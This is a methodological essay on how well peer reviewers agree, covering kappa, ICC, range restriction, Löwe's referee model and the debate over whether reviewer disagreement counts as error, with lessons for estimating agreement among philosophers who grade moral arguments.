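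Some philosophers object to the standards referees apply rather than to the number of papers they reject. In *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, Katzav and Vaesen (2017) examine changes of editorial policy at the journal *Mind* under G. E. Moore and his successor, Gilbert Ryle. They argue, partly from this history, that peer review in philosophy has long favoured some philosophical approaches over others and still does. In their view, mainstream journals judge rigour and clarity by the standards of analytic philosophy, which count against work from other traditions.

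Partisanship among philosophers can raise the agreement between two referees as well as lower it. Suppose the profession consists of two schools of thought of equal size. Referees from the same school have a single-rater reliability of 0.5, and scores from different schools are unrelated. An editor who picks pairs at random from the whole profession will find a reliability of about 0.25. An editor who recruits from only one school will find 0.5, and may conclude that the journal has unusually good referees.

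Mainstream journals are probably closer to the second case. Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* quotes Katzav and Vaesen as accepting that there is "widespread agreement among mainstream philosophers" about how to do philosophy. They object that nobody has shown the shared method to be reliable. If they are right, a high coefficient from *Mind* would partly reflect whom its editors ask to referee.

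A researcher who hires philosophers to grade moral arguments faces the same choice. Two utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, may agree closely about an argument that a doctor should lie to spare a patient pain. They may agree less closely with a Kantian, who may hold that lying is wrong even when it does good. The researcher could raise reliability by hiring only utilitarians, but readers would need to know that to interpret the resulting coefficient. Researchers who report agreement among graders should therefore state how they chose the graders and which moral theories the graders favour.

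Other complaints, based on philosophers' experience as authors, referees and editors, have opposite implications for how much referees agree. Lumer (2018), in *Reviews in Philosophy*, argues that reviewers filter out poor articles but also reject a lot of worthwhile work, including much of the most innovative. He thinks the resulting drift towards the mainstream is especially strong in ethics journals. If so, ethics referees may agree rather well and still make bad decisions, because they share a preference for familiar work. A philosopher quoted in Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023) complains that referees give too much weight to their own, often idiosyncratic, judgements. If that is the main problem, referees should agree less. Neither philosopher provides measurements that would show which tendency is stronger.

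The philosopher who made the second complaint suggests a method that could produce one. Referees would say how cogent a paper's central arguments are, and then, separately, whether they think most other experts would agree with that verdict. A journal could compare each referee's prediction with the other referee's opinion. Graders of moral arguments could answer the same two questions. The researcher would then learn which disagreements the graders had expected and which surprised them, perhaps because one of them had missed an equivocation.

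*Philosophy Journal Horror Stories (updated)* (Daily Nous, 2021) also collects some authors' stories of papers that one referee admired and another dismissed. Such stories would be common at almost any realistic level of agreement. In the example of 200 manuscripts, where kappa is 0.17, the reviewers split on 35% of papers. If kappa were 0.5, with each reviewer still accepting 30%, they would split on 21%. Either rate would leave many authors aggrieved, and those whose referees agreed have little reason to contribute a story.

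A paper that one journal rejects and another accepts is even weaker evidence. One referee quoted in Daily Nous' *Reasons You Rejected a Paper* says he has rejected papers for *Mind* that he would have conditionally accepted for *Acta Analytica*, which he considers less demanding, though his opinion of the paper would be the same in both cases. Two philosophers grading the same moral argument can also differ because they apply different standards, if one asks whether it would earn a good mark in an undergraduate course and the other whether it belongs in a journal.

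### Which figure to use for philosophy

The evidence does not support a lower baseline for philosophy than for the sciences. Wherever researchers have measured both the humanities and the sciences, reviewers in the humanities have agreed with each other about as much as reviewers in the sciences, or more. The rejection rates, the history of *Mind* and the authors' complaints are all compatible with either high or low agreement among philosophers, so they do not change this conclusion.

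The evidence also does not show that reviewers in philosophy agree to the same degree as reviewers in the sciences. The most defensible choice is to keep the general figure of about 0.3 for one grader's score on a scale and state that it comes from other fields. The average kappa of 0.17 can serve as a provisional baseline for pass or fail verdicts, with the same caveat. If two philosophers reach an ICC of only 0.1 on moral arguments, the researcher cannot excuse the result by saying that philosophers are known to disagree more than other academics. An ICC of 0.45 would show more agreement than peer reviewers usually reach, but not necessarily more than philosophers usually reach.

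A journal could easily replace this borrowed figure by publishing a table of how often its first two referees gave each combination of verdicts before any discussion, and how often a first report ended the review. The table would have to include rejected papers. In an article that Daily Nous reports on, Caroline Schaffalitzky de Muckadell and Esben Nedenskov Petersen call on philosophy journals to release the reviews of papers they publish. Those reviews would be instructive, but they would leave out most of the papers that both referees had recommended rejecting. Even a complete table would not show why referees disagreed, and Löwe argues that kappa could not settle the corresponding question of whether mathematics is a special case. But the table would give graders of moral arguments a baseline from their own discipline.

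## Correcting the figure for what the coefficient hides

A reliability of 0.3 depends on the reviewers' skill, how much the manuscripts differ in quality, how often reviewers use each verdict, and whether one verdict covers several questions. The same reviewers can produce a respectable coefficient on one set of manuscripts and a coefficient near zero on another. Before comparing graders of moral arguments with peer reviewers, a researcher has to know how much of any gap differences in these factors could explain.

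### When all the proposals are strong

In a 2018 study, Pier and colleagues put 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded through a mock version of the agency's review. From 83 ratings they estimated a reliability of exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.14. They cautioned that they could not say whether this would hold for all applications, but a later article cited the study as support for the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

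Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) reject that conclusion in *When zero may not be zero*. The 25 proposals came from roughly the best 18% of applications, so they differed less in quality than applications in general. This lowers reliability, an effect called range restriction. The earlier example, with a variance of 1 from manuscripts and 2 from reviewers, shows how large the effect can be if quality follows a bell curve.

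| Manuscripts reviewed | Variance in quality | Reviewer variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Better half | 0.36 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Top tenth | 0.17 | 2 | 0.08 |

The reviewers are equally noisy in every row. Only the differences between the manuscripts shrink.

Erosheva and colleagues analyzed two sets of scores that covered weak applications as well as strong ones. The American Institute of Biological Sciences had three reviewers score each of 72 applications, and the NIH supplied a random sample of 2,076. Single-rater reliability was 0.37 at the institute and 0.34 at the NIH. The researchers then ranked the applications by average score and estimated reliability again for only the best ones. The estimate fell to zero once they had discarded about the lowest-ranked 30%. When they kept only the worst applications instead, the estimate stayed at or near zero until they had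 included more than the bottom 40 to 45%.

This exercise exaggerates the effect, because Erosheva and colleagues selected applications by the same scores they then used to measure agreement. Some applications reach the top group because their reviewers all happened to be generous, which makes the averages in that group artificially similar. In the running example, selecting the better half by the average of three reviews would produce a reliability estimate of zero. If three new reviewers scored the same half, their reliability would be about 0.24.

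Pier and colleagues collected new scores for proposals that the NIH had already selected, so their zero needs a different explanation. Range restriction combined with chance is a plausible one. Suppose NIH reviewers have a reliability of one third and the agency had selected exactly the best 18% of proposals. Reliability among those proposals would be about 0.10, and a study of this size would report zero about one time in five. If the agency had instead relied on the average of three reviews, it would have selected some weaker proposals. Reliability would then be about 0.21, and the study would report zero only about one time in 25.

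Exact zeros are common in small studies because of how researchers estimate the ICC. The formula subtracts the variation within items from the variation between them. When the result is negative, standard methods set the estimate to zero. Erosheva and colleagues show that this can easily happen with three reviewers per proposal, even when the true value is above zero.

Range restriction may explain the zero, but not why reviewers' reliability is low in general. The figures of 0.34 and 0.37 cover the full range of applications and are only slightly above the general baseline of 0.3. Erosheva and colleagues describe agreement as good, with coefficients above 0.6, but those coefficients are for the average of three reviewers.

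Formulas can convert a coefficient from a restricted range into an estimate for the full range. The Australian Research Council's figures of about 0.2 come from the top 78% of proposals, and would rise to about 0.3 if the council had removed exactly the worst 22%. The figure of 0.17 for the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, whose editors turned away nearly two thirds of submissions before review, would rise to about 0.4 if they had turned away exactly the worst. Real screening makes mistakes and so restricts the range less, so both corrections are probably too large. The formulas also assume that reviewers disagree equally at every level of quality, but in the data Erosheva and colleagues analysed, reviewers disagreed most about middling applications. A researcher would do better to find a baseline with a similar range than to correct one with a different range.

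Items that differ can still receive a narrow spread of scores. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers for one Norwegian funder, the Foundation Dam, were on average only 0.54 points from an application's mean score on a seven-point scale. This was the smallest disagreement among the four funders, yet Dam also had the lowest ICC, 0.18. At the Kavli Trust, the average distance was 1.00 and the ICC was 0.26. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute Dam's low ICC to range restriction, since its scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, about half of Kavli's 1.64. But Dam's reviewers may have avoided the ends of the scale, which would shrink their disagreements and the differences between applications in the same proportion and leave the ICC unchanged. As a fraction of the standard deviation, disagreement was about the same at the two funders (0.64 at Dam and 0.61 at Kavli).

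Even when range restriction is the cause, a low coefficient can matter. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that if a different set of reviewers would probably have reversed a funding decision, the process is unreliable whatever the reason. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that the NIH usually sets its funding cutoff between the top 10% and the top 20% of applications. An agency that funds so few proposals needs its reviewers to distinguish between strong ones, but the article cites a reanalysis of NIH grants in which scores within the top 20% barely predicted later success, with an accuracy of 0.54 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

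The right baseline for moral arguments depends on where the arguments come from. A hundred answers from one capable language model may differ as little as the funded proposals did, while a mix of student essays and published articles would vary much more. A researcher could also raise the coefficient by including bad arguments. In the running example, replacing ten of a hundred arguments with ones that average four points worse would raise the ICC from 0.33 to about 0.55, although the graders would be no better at judging the other ninety.

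### When nearly every verdict is the same

Kappa has a related problem at a journal that rejects nearly every paper. Suppose two reviewers each recommend 5 papers in every 100. They both reject 91, both accept 1 and disagree on 8, so they agree on 92%. Two reviewers who chose at random at those rates would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. The reviewers of the 200 manuscripts in the earlier example had about the same kappa, though they agreed on just 65%. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this combination of high agreement and low kappa, now known as the kappa paradox, in 1990.

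The low kappa reflects a real problem for an editor looking for the few papers worth publishing, because when one of these reviewers recommends a paper, the other does so only one time in five. But kappa should not be treated as a measure of the reviewers' skill. If each reviewer independently recommends 80% of the papers that deserve publication and 10% of those that do not, their agreement still depends on the share of submissions that deserve publication.

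| Papers that deserve publication | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.49 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.20 |
| 2% | 82% | 0.10 |

As good papers become rarer, a larger share of recommendations are mistaken, and the reviewers seldom mistakenly recommend the same paper. Even a very low rate of false alarms can lower kappa in this way. Löwe considers a test that catches 90% of flawed items and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Two runs of the test have a kappa of 0.83 if a fifth of the items are flawed, but only 0.57 if 2% are.

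Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa, but these can mislead in the other direction. One of them, the G-index, sets chance agreement for two categories at 50%, regardless of how often raters use each category. The index would be 0.84 for the journal that rejects nearly everything, but two reviewers who each rejected 95% of papers at random would score 0.81. Publishing the full table of verdicts is more useful than switching coefficients, because it shows readers how often reviewers agreed on acceptances and on rejections.

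*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81 to 82% of cases for poorer applications, but in only 33 to 35% for the top-scoring ones. As with the NeurIPS committees, this gap may reflect how rare favourable verdicts were, rather than reviewers recognising bad work more easily than good work. If the percentages describe how often a second reviewer repeated a first reviewer's verdict, only about 21% of verdicts were favourable. Random verdicts at that rate would match 79% of rejections and 21% of acceptances, so reviewers did only a little better than chance on both, with a kappa of about 0.16. When the same study measured disagreement in points, reviewers were further apart on the poorer applications, which also covered a wider part of the scale.

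A rubric criterion that almost every argument meets will cause the same problem. If 95 arguments in 100 are free of contradictions, two philosophers could agree on 92% of them and still have a kappa of 0.16. The researcher should not drop the criterion just because kappa is low. They would need a set with more contradictory arguments to find out whether the philosophers can recognise them.

### When one verdict answers two questions

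A recommendation to reject may mean that the reviewer found a fatal flaw or that the paper seemed dull. Because it can mean either, referees who catch every flaw can still have a kappa of only 0.17 in Löwe's model. In the model, e is the share of papers with a fatal flaw, m is the chance that a referee spots such a flaw, and p is the chance of a favourable verdict from a referee who has found none. The parameter p covers everything from the importance of the result to the referee's liking for the subject.

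The kappa of 0.17 comes from setting e to 0.2, m to 1 and p to 0.5. In every 100 papers, both referees reject the 20 with a fatal flaw. They judge the other 80 on merit, independently and with even odds, so they agree on 40 of those and on 60 in total. Each referee accepts 40 papers and rejects 60, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17.

The general formula, with Löwe's denominator factored, is

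κ = e(1 − e)m²p / [(1 − em)(1 − p + emp)]

Detection enters as m² because both referees have to spot a flaw for it to bring their verdicts together. With e at 0.2, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of spotting a flaw (m) | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

In the last column, referees accept every paper in which they find no flaw, and kappa tracks their ability to find flaws fairly well. When taste also affects their decisions, kappa falls sharply. Löwe thinks a p of 0.5 or less is realistic for mathematics journals, though he bases this on his experience as an editor because nobody has measured it. He says kappa is always below 0.2 in that range, but his table has one exception, 0.23 for perfect referees when 30% of papers are flawed.

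Mixed questions can therefore make good reviewers look bad, but they probably do not cause most of the disagreement in peer review. If they did, reviewers would agree closely when journals ask only about soundness, but the ratings of separate criteria showed that reviewers do not.

Graders of moral arguments should still judge flaws and merit separately. If two philosophers disagree about whether an argument should pass, the researcher can then see whether one found an equivocation the other missed, or whether both thought the argument valid but one found it trivial.

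### Agreement in mathematics and theoretical computer science

If any reviewers can settle whether a paper is correct, mathematicians should be able to. Mathematics journals usually ask only one referee, so in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) studied conferences instead. They obtained scores from one conference in mathematics and seven in theoretical computer science, a field whose main results are also theorems. They reduced all the scores to three categories and computed a weighted kappa, with half credit for verdicts one category apart. When a paper had more than two referees, they picked two at random and averaged the results of 100 draws.

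Weighted kappa was 0.78 for the mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for the theoretical computer science conferences. For comparison, Geist and colleagues applied the same measure to published data from two neuroscience journals and two information-systems conferences, where it ranged from −0.04 to 0.29 and averaged 0.13.

Differences in how often referees used each verdict do not explain the whole gap. At the information-systems conference with the lowest kappa, 70% of all verdicts were in the middle category, which left little variation for referees to agree about. But the mathematics conference had almost as high a share, 63%, and its referees gave identical verdicts on 69 of 76 papers. Discussion may have contributed to this agreement. Programme committees at such conferences typically debate submissions online for about a week, and the published data include only one score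 from each referee. A single conference with 76 papers is also a weak basis for a claim about mathematics as a whole.

Geist and colleagues also surveyed journal editors, and the 13 replies cast doubt on the idea that mathematicians agree because they can tell whether a proof is correct. Only six editors said that referees should check every proof in detail, and on average the editors estimated that about half of referees do a good job of checking correctness. From 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals and more than 100 referee reports, Greiffenhagen found that mathematicians accept that peer review does not guarantee correctness. With m = 0.5, e = 0.2 and p = 0.5, Löwe's model predicts a kappa of just 0.04, far below what Geist and colleagues measured.

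Löwe suggests that mathematicians may instead have unusually similar tastes. He adds a parameter, c, for the chance that two referees agree about a paper in which neither has found a flaw. If their tastes are independent and p is 0.5, c is also 0.5. Raising c to 0.8 increases kappa from 0.17 to 0.67 for referees who catch every flaw, and from 0.04 to 0.56 for those who catch half. This increase in shared taste therefore affects kappa much more than doubling the proportion of flaws that referees catch.

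For this reason, Löwe argues that kappa cannot settle whether mathematicians have special access to the truth about proofs. Very different referees can have the same kappa, even without shared tastes. Kappa is 0.14 for perfect referees when e is 0.2 and p is 0.45, and also for referees who miss a fifth of all flaws when e is 0.295 and p is 0.5. Kappa also cannot distinguish referees who could find every error but look only 70% of the time from referees who always look and find 70% of errors.

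Testing m directly would require papers with known errors. Such a test is easier to arrange for moral arguments than for mathematics. A researcher could rewrite ten sound arguments so that a key term changes meaning partway through, mix them in with the rest, and count how many each philosopher catches.

### A checklist for published coefficients

Before using a published coefficient as a baseline, a researcher should find out:

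- whether it describes one rater or the average of several, and whether the raters had discussed the items first
- who had already removed weak or strong items, and whether they used the same scores that produced the coefficient
- how often raters gave each verdict, preferably from the full table
- how many points apart two raters of the same item typically were, and how much of the scale they used
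- whether the verdict combined a search for faults with a judgement of merit
- how wide the confidence interval is, especially if the estimate is zero

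## Deciding whether disagreement among reviewers is error

Even a coefficient that passes every check on that list doesn't show whether the reviewers who disagreed had made mistakes. If one philosopher gives an argument 6 out of 7 and another gives it 3, one of them may have misread it, or they may value different things in an argument. A researcher who sees the gap as error will train the graders or average more scores. But if the gap is a reasonable difference of opinion, training may only teach the graders to hide their disagreement.

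### The case for calling it error

Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, gathered measures of agreement from journals and funders in many disciplines. The article first appeared in 1991 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, alongside commentaries by other researchers. One commentator, the psychologist Donald Laming, counted 58 coefficients in the article's tables, 50 of them between 0.18 and 0.40.

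Researchers trained in psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, tend to regard such figures as damning. Lee identifies the assumptions behind this view, which amount to the following argument:

1. Every submission has an overall quality that a single number can express.
2. A reviewer's job is to find that number.
3. Reviewers who do the job well will therefore give the same submission similar scores.
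4. In practice their scores differ widely, and reliability falls far below the 0.8 or 0.9 that some psychometricians want.
5. A test with such low reliability does not measure what it claims to measure.

The conclusion is that peer review is a poor test of quality and that its decisions are largely arbitrary.

Two studies of funding decisions that Lee cites seem to support this. At the Australian Research Council, researchers put a 95% confidence interval around each proposal's rating and found few proposals far from the cutoff for funding. At the US National Science Foundation, a new panel's ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. Stevan Harnad quotes the second study's conclusion that about half of a proposal's fate depends on "apparently random elements". The two figures are consistent if the foundation funds about half of all proposals, because two panels choosing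 at random would then disagree on half of them, twice the rate the study found.

Both studies show that a decision depends on who the reviewers are, but not that the reviewers were careless. Two panels with firm, well-reasoned but opposed standards would reverse each other's decisions just as often as two panels that guessed. Concluding that the reviewers made errors requires assuming that each proposal has one true score.

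Cicchetti thought training could raise agreement, and his best evidence was a study in which nine judges assessed review articles in the health sciences after practising on other articles and attending a one-hour training session. Their ICC for overall scientific quality was 0.71. They agreed much less on whether the data supported the conclusions, mainly because of the three research assistants, whose ICC on that question was barely above 0.1. The ICC was above 0.6 among the three experts in methodology and among the three physicians with research training.

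This suggests that the question had better and worse answers and that experience helped judges find them. The groups were tiny, though, and Cicchetti reports no comparison with untrained judges. Training can also make graders agree by convention. If a researcher tells them to deduct two points from any argument that ignores consequences, their scores will converge whether or not the rule is good.

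### Reviewers chosen to differ

John Bailar, a former editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, replied that Cicchetti had mistaken the purpose of peer review, which is to improve decisions about publication and funding. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce expressed a similar view in the title of a 1993 commentary, *Reliability is neither to be expected nor desired in peer review*.

Bailar argues from how editors choose reviewers. An editor might send a trial of a blood pressure drug to a cardiologist, a pharmacologist and a statistician. Each will notice different strengths and problems, so there is no reason to expect their verdicts to match. If they agree too much, Bailar infers that the editor chose people with overlapping knowledge and that some of them were redundant.

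Cicchetti answered that the three specialists could still agree on whether the trial was worth supporting, and would surely agree more than reviewers picked at random. In his experience, serious disagreements arose mostly when editors sent papers to the wrong reviewers. He also argued that the qualities of good research go together, since people who ask important questions tend to design their studies well and write clearly.

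How much agreement to expect depends on whether he is right about that. Suppose each specialist judges a different aspect of the paper and makes no mistakes. The correlation between two specialists' scores will then equal the correlation between the two aspects. If good statistics and good pharmacology are unrelated, flawless reviewers will have a reliability of zero. If they correlate at 0.3, the reviewers' reliability will match the general baseline. So a coefficient of 0.3 could come from perfect specialists or from generalists who make many mistakes.

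Specialisation cannot be the main explanation, because reliability is low even when reviewers rate the same criterion. And if editors do assemble complementary panels, two panels with the same mix of expertise should reach the same decision. Lee considers testing this by comparing editors instead of reviewers, but in 2012 she found almost no research on it. The NeurIPS experiments come fairly close to such a test, and the committees' frequent disagreements suggest that combining several views does not by itself make decisions repeatable.

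Hill, in *Disagreements in peer review*, adds that if we expected reviewers to agree, there would be little reason to ask for more than one review. But asking for several also makes sense if their disagreement is noise, because averaging reduces it. The practice of inviting several reviewers therefore doesn't show whether their disagreement is error.

Bailar also held that reviewers only supply information and that good editors don't count votes. His own journal sometimes published papers that three reviewers had recommended rejecting. Editors elsewhere have followed recommendations more closely. Cicchetti reports on 1,313 manuscripts at the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* between 1973 and 1978. The editor accepted 81% of papers when both reviewers recommended acceptance subject to revision, and 18% when one recommended that and the other recommended rejection. The second reviewer's comments,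 and not just the verdict, may have persuaded the editor. Even so, the fate of a paper with one favourable review depended heavily on who wrote the other.

Editors sometimes choose reviewers for their opposing opinions as well as their different expertise. Henry Roediger, who edited a journal of experimental psychology for five years, would send a paper supporting one theory to a proponent of that theory and to someone who favoured a rival theory. He expected both to reject a paper with a fatal flaw, such as poor reasoning. If the paper had no obvious flaw, the theory's proponent would typically like it and the other reviewer would ask for more research, often because they weighed the same facts differently. An editor could avoid such splits by consulting only like-minded reviewers, but Roediger assumed nobody would seriously propose that.

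If most reviews followed this pattern, kappas would be negative. Suppose a fifth of papers have fatal flaws, and both reviewers reject those but split on all the others. They will agree on 20% of papers, compared with the 52% expected by chance, and kappa will be −0.67. The average kappa for journals is 0.17, so either editors pair opponents much less often than this or the opponents often agree.

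Graders of moral arguments usually have similar training, read the whole argument and answer the same question about it, so differences in these things seldom explain their disagreement. A researcher who deliberately pairs a utilitarian with a Kantian should expect them to differ about how persuasive an argument is, but not about whether it contradicts itself.

### When reviewers share a criterion but apply it differently

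Lee's main argument covers reviewers with the same expertise who answer the same question:

1. Two reviewers can agree that a criterion such as novelty matters, and even on its definition, without agreeing on which papers meet it.
2. The definition does not settle their disagreement, because it leaves open which respects matter most.
3. Competent experts can reasonably differ about that.
4. Two competent reviewers can therefore give different scores without either making a mistake.
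5. Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement in peer review is of this kind.

She concludes that low reliability does not by itself show that reviewers' judgements are arbitrary. She draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that two scientists may both value accuracy and still disagree about which of two theories is more accurate. Graders of moral arguments may likewise share a criterion such as "considers what is at stake" and apply it differently. One philosopher may look for the patient's fear of dying, and another for the effect of lies on trust in doctors.

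As evidence, Lee cites a study by Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg of more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to journals of the American Psychological Association. Two reviewers of the same manuscript mostly wrote about different things, and rarely made the same criticism or contradicted each other. Lee takes this to mean that they considered different features of the paper most relevant. But the same pattern would appear if every manuscript had many faults and each reviewer noticed only a few of them.

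The scores from *SciPost Physics* are also evidence that Lee's explanation is not the main one. If reviewers disagreed mostly because they applied criteria differently, they should have agreed much more about validity than about originality, because validity leaves less room for interpretation. Thelwall and Hołyst found little difference in agreement between the two.

The error view is also incomplete. At the Australian Research Council, North American reviewers gave higher ratings than Australian ones, and reviewers the applicants nominated gave higher ratings than those the panel chose. These differences look like errors, but according to Lee they account for little of the variance. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, so neither side can assume it supports their view.

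Lee defends only some disagreements. She argues that during a scientific revolution, the evidence is mixed enough for both camps to be reasonable. She leaves open whether this is true in ordinary periods. She also mentions reviewers who rejected work because they thought it lacked novelty or significance, though it later won Nobel Prizes. They applied a criterion in their own way but may still have applied it badly.

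She also accepts that reasonable reviewers can produce arbitrary outcomes, since their standards differ and an author's fate may depend on which reviewers the editor happens to consult. This is less of a problem in disciplines with many leading journals, such as philosophy and psychology, where a good paper that one journal rejects can go to another. An argument in a researcher's data set gets no second chance, so if only one philosopher scores it, the score partly depends on which philosopher that was, however thoughtful the judgement.

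### Finding mistakes

Wray (2025) goes further than Lee. In *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat*, he argues that critics have overemphasized agreement and that a lack of it does not discredit peer review, because peer review is effective at finding mistakes.

If that is what peer review is for, reviewers are most useful when they find different mistakes. Two reviewers who each catch half of all errors will together catch three quarters if their catches are statistically independent, but only half if they always catch the same errors. A low kappa is not an objection to Wray's view either, because in Löwe's model referees can catch every fatal flaw and still have a low kappa.

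The same model gives low kappas for referees who miss most flaws, so his claim that reviewers find mistakes needs separate evidence. Some of the evidence is discouraging. Lee mentions studies in which reviewers failed to catch basic statistical mistakes, and mathematics journal editors surveyed by Geist and colleagues thought that only about half of referees check correctness well. The weaker claim that peer review catches more mistakes than editors would catch alone may still be true.

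The defence also fails when reviewers contradict each other about whether an argument contains a mistake. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. If one philosopher calls an argument valid and another calls it invalid, one of them is wrong, though differences of emphasis, expertise or moral theory might explain the error.

It can be hard to tell whether the two philosophers are judging the same argument, because moral arguments often leave premises unstated. For example, someone might argue: "The truth would make the patient suffer, and only a lie can prevent that. Doctors have a duty to prevent suffering. So the doctor should lie." A philosopher who reads the duty as overriding all others will correctly find the argument valid, while one who reads it as one duty among several will correctly find it invalid, because a duty not to lie might outweigh it.

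A single score for overall quality mixes the two cases. To separate them, a researcher can ask both philosophers to write out the premises and mark the step that fails. If they list the same premises but disagree about whether the conclusion follows, one of them has made a mistake. If they agree that it follows but disagree about whether preventing suffering overrides every other duty, they may have a reasonable disagreement about ethics.

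### Telling reasonable difference from arbitrariness

One test is to have the same graders score the same arguments again a few weeks later, in a new order and without seeing their old scores. In the running example, differences between the items account for a third of the variance. If the graders are equally severe, the correlation between a grader's two sets of scores shows how much of the other two thirds is lasting disagreement between graders and how much is random error.

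| Correlation between a grader's two sets of scores | Shared by all graders | Stable but personal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 47% | 20% |

When graders score the same arguments more than once, differences between a grader's own scores are noise and cannot be reasonable disagreement. Disagreement between graders that persists across repeat scoring might be reasonable, but it might also come from prejudice, which is stable too. Graders who remember their old scores will also look more consistent than they are. Repeat scoring therefore gives an upper limit on how much of the disagreement is reasonable.

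Whether disagreement among graders is error affects how to interpret their average grade. Adding graders reduces both noise and the influence of any one person's standards. But if much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between graders, the average will settle on the typical opinion of the kind of philosopher the researcher recruits. A different pool of philosophers might have a different typical opinion, and adding more graders from the first pool would not reveal it.

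Some stable differences between reviewers may only reflect how they use the scale. Laming compared reviewing with experiments in which people identify musical tones by number. However many tones there were, listeners did no better than if they could reliably identify five, even though the human ear can detect about 2,000 steps in the same range. They improved when they heard a fixed reference tone first. Laming inferred that people judge against a shifting frame of reference, and estimated that this could limit the correlation between two reviewers to about 0.33.

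That figure is close to the usual coefficients, but judging tones is very different from judging manuscripts, and the trained judges of review articles reached an agreement of 0.71. Still, a researcher could adapt the reference tone by giving half the graders a few sample arguments with fixed scores. If those graders agree more than the others about new arguments, part of the original disagreement was about what a 5 means.

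Comparing the graders' reasons can show roughly how many faults they miss. Suppose one philosopher reports 12 equivocations in a hundred arguments, another reports 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The first found 5 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of about 50%. If the first philosopher's 12 are about half of all the equivocations, the total is about 24. Together the two reported 17, so there are probably about seven that neither reported. The estimate assumes that the reported faults are real and equally hard to spot. If some are obvious, both philosophers will list them, and the estimate of missed faults will be too low.

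The researcher can then show each philosopher the faults that only the other reported. A philosopher who replies "I missed that" has admitted an error. One who replies "I saw that, but it doesn't affect the conclusion" disagrees with the other about how much the fault matters. Fiske and Fogg's reviews do not show which of these happened, because a reviewer who left out a criticism may have missed the fault or thought it unimportant.

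Discussion can serve the same purpose if the graders record their scores and reasons beforehand. Hill wants reviewers to discuss their differences before anyone combines their scores, because averaging too early discards the reasons. Whether a changed score reveals an error depends on why the grader changed it. A grader who lowers a score after noticing an equivocation has corrected a mistake. Moving halfway towards a colleague's score without giving a reason may only be politeness. At ICLR, most of the gap between reviewers remained after discussion. The remaining gap may reflect considered differences, or reviewers who did not bother to reconsider.

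### What agreement among philosophers is worth

Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that on many questions, agreement among philosophers gives us no reason to believe the view they share.

Her argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

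Smith thinks philosophers are probably independent enough, since they influence one another mostly through arguments. She doubts that they are accurate enough, because of myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. A philosopher who starts with a firm opinion will usually keep it whether or not it is right, and we have no general reason to think that most philosophers start out right. She thinks the problem is most serious for concrete questions, such as how to live a good life, on which people hold convictions before they study philosophy.

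Even if philosophers have a slight tendency to respond to good arguments, most of them may still end up wrong, because the result also depends on how many start out right. If half do, and discussion changes a few more minds for the better than for the worse, the majority will end up right. But if only 40% do, a net gain of five percentage points still leaves the majority wrong. We cannot check how many started out right without already knowing the answer.

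This conclusion does not directly apply to scores for argument quality. A grader can notice that a key term changes meaning without knowing whether the doctor should lie. Smith distinguishes being right about philosophical questions from being good at philosophy, and notes that people can use strong philosophical skills to defend false claims. Two philosophers could therefore judge arguments reliably even if both were wrong about lying.

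However, the bias behind her conclusion transfers. In a 1979 experiment she describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. The participants judged the strength of evidence, which is close to what graders of moral arguments do.

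Such a bias can raise agreement while making the scores worse. Suppose, in the running example, that half the arguments defend lying and half oppose it, and that graders add half a point to arguments for their own side and subtract half a point from the others. Two graders on the same side will have an ICC of 0.38 instead of 0.33, and two on opposite sides will have 0.23. High agreement is therefore better evidence of good grading when the graders disagree about lying than when they share a view.

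A researcher can measure the bias by asking graders for their own opinion on each moral question, preferably well before they see the arguments. The arguments should include matched pairs that use the same equivocation, once to defend lying and once to oppose it. A grader who catches the equivocation only in the argument whose conclusion they reject has made an error, even if every like-minded colleague gives the same scores.

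## Estimating how far graders of moral argument can agree

The baseline of about 0.3 comes from reviewers of manuscripts and grant proposals. Their task differs from grading moral arguments in ways that affect how closely two people can agree.

| | Journal reviewer | Grader of moral arguments | Likely effect on graders' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the paper sound, new, important and right for this journal? | How good is the reasoning? | Slightly higher |
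| Length of text | Many pages | Often a page or less | Higher |
| Spread of quality | Wide, unless editors screen first | Narrow if one language model wrote everything, wide in a mixed set | Lower or higher |
| Training | Often in different specialisms | Usually all in philosophy, but divided over moral theory | Higher on validity, lower on persuasiveness |
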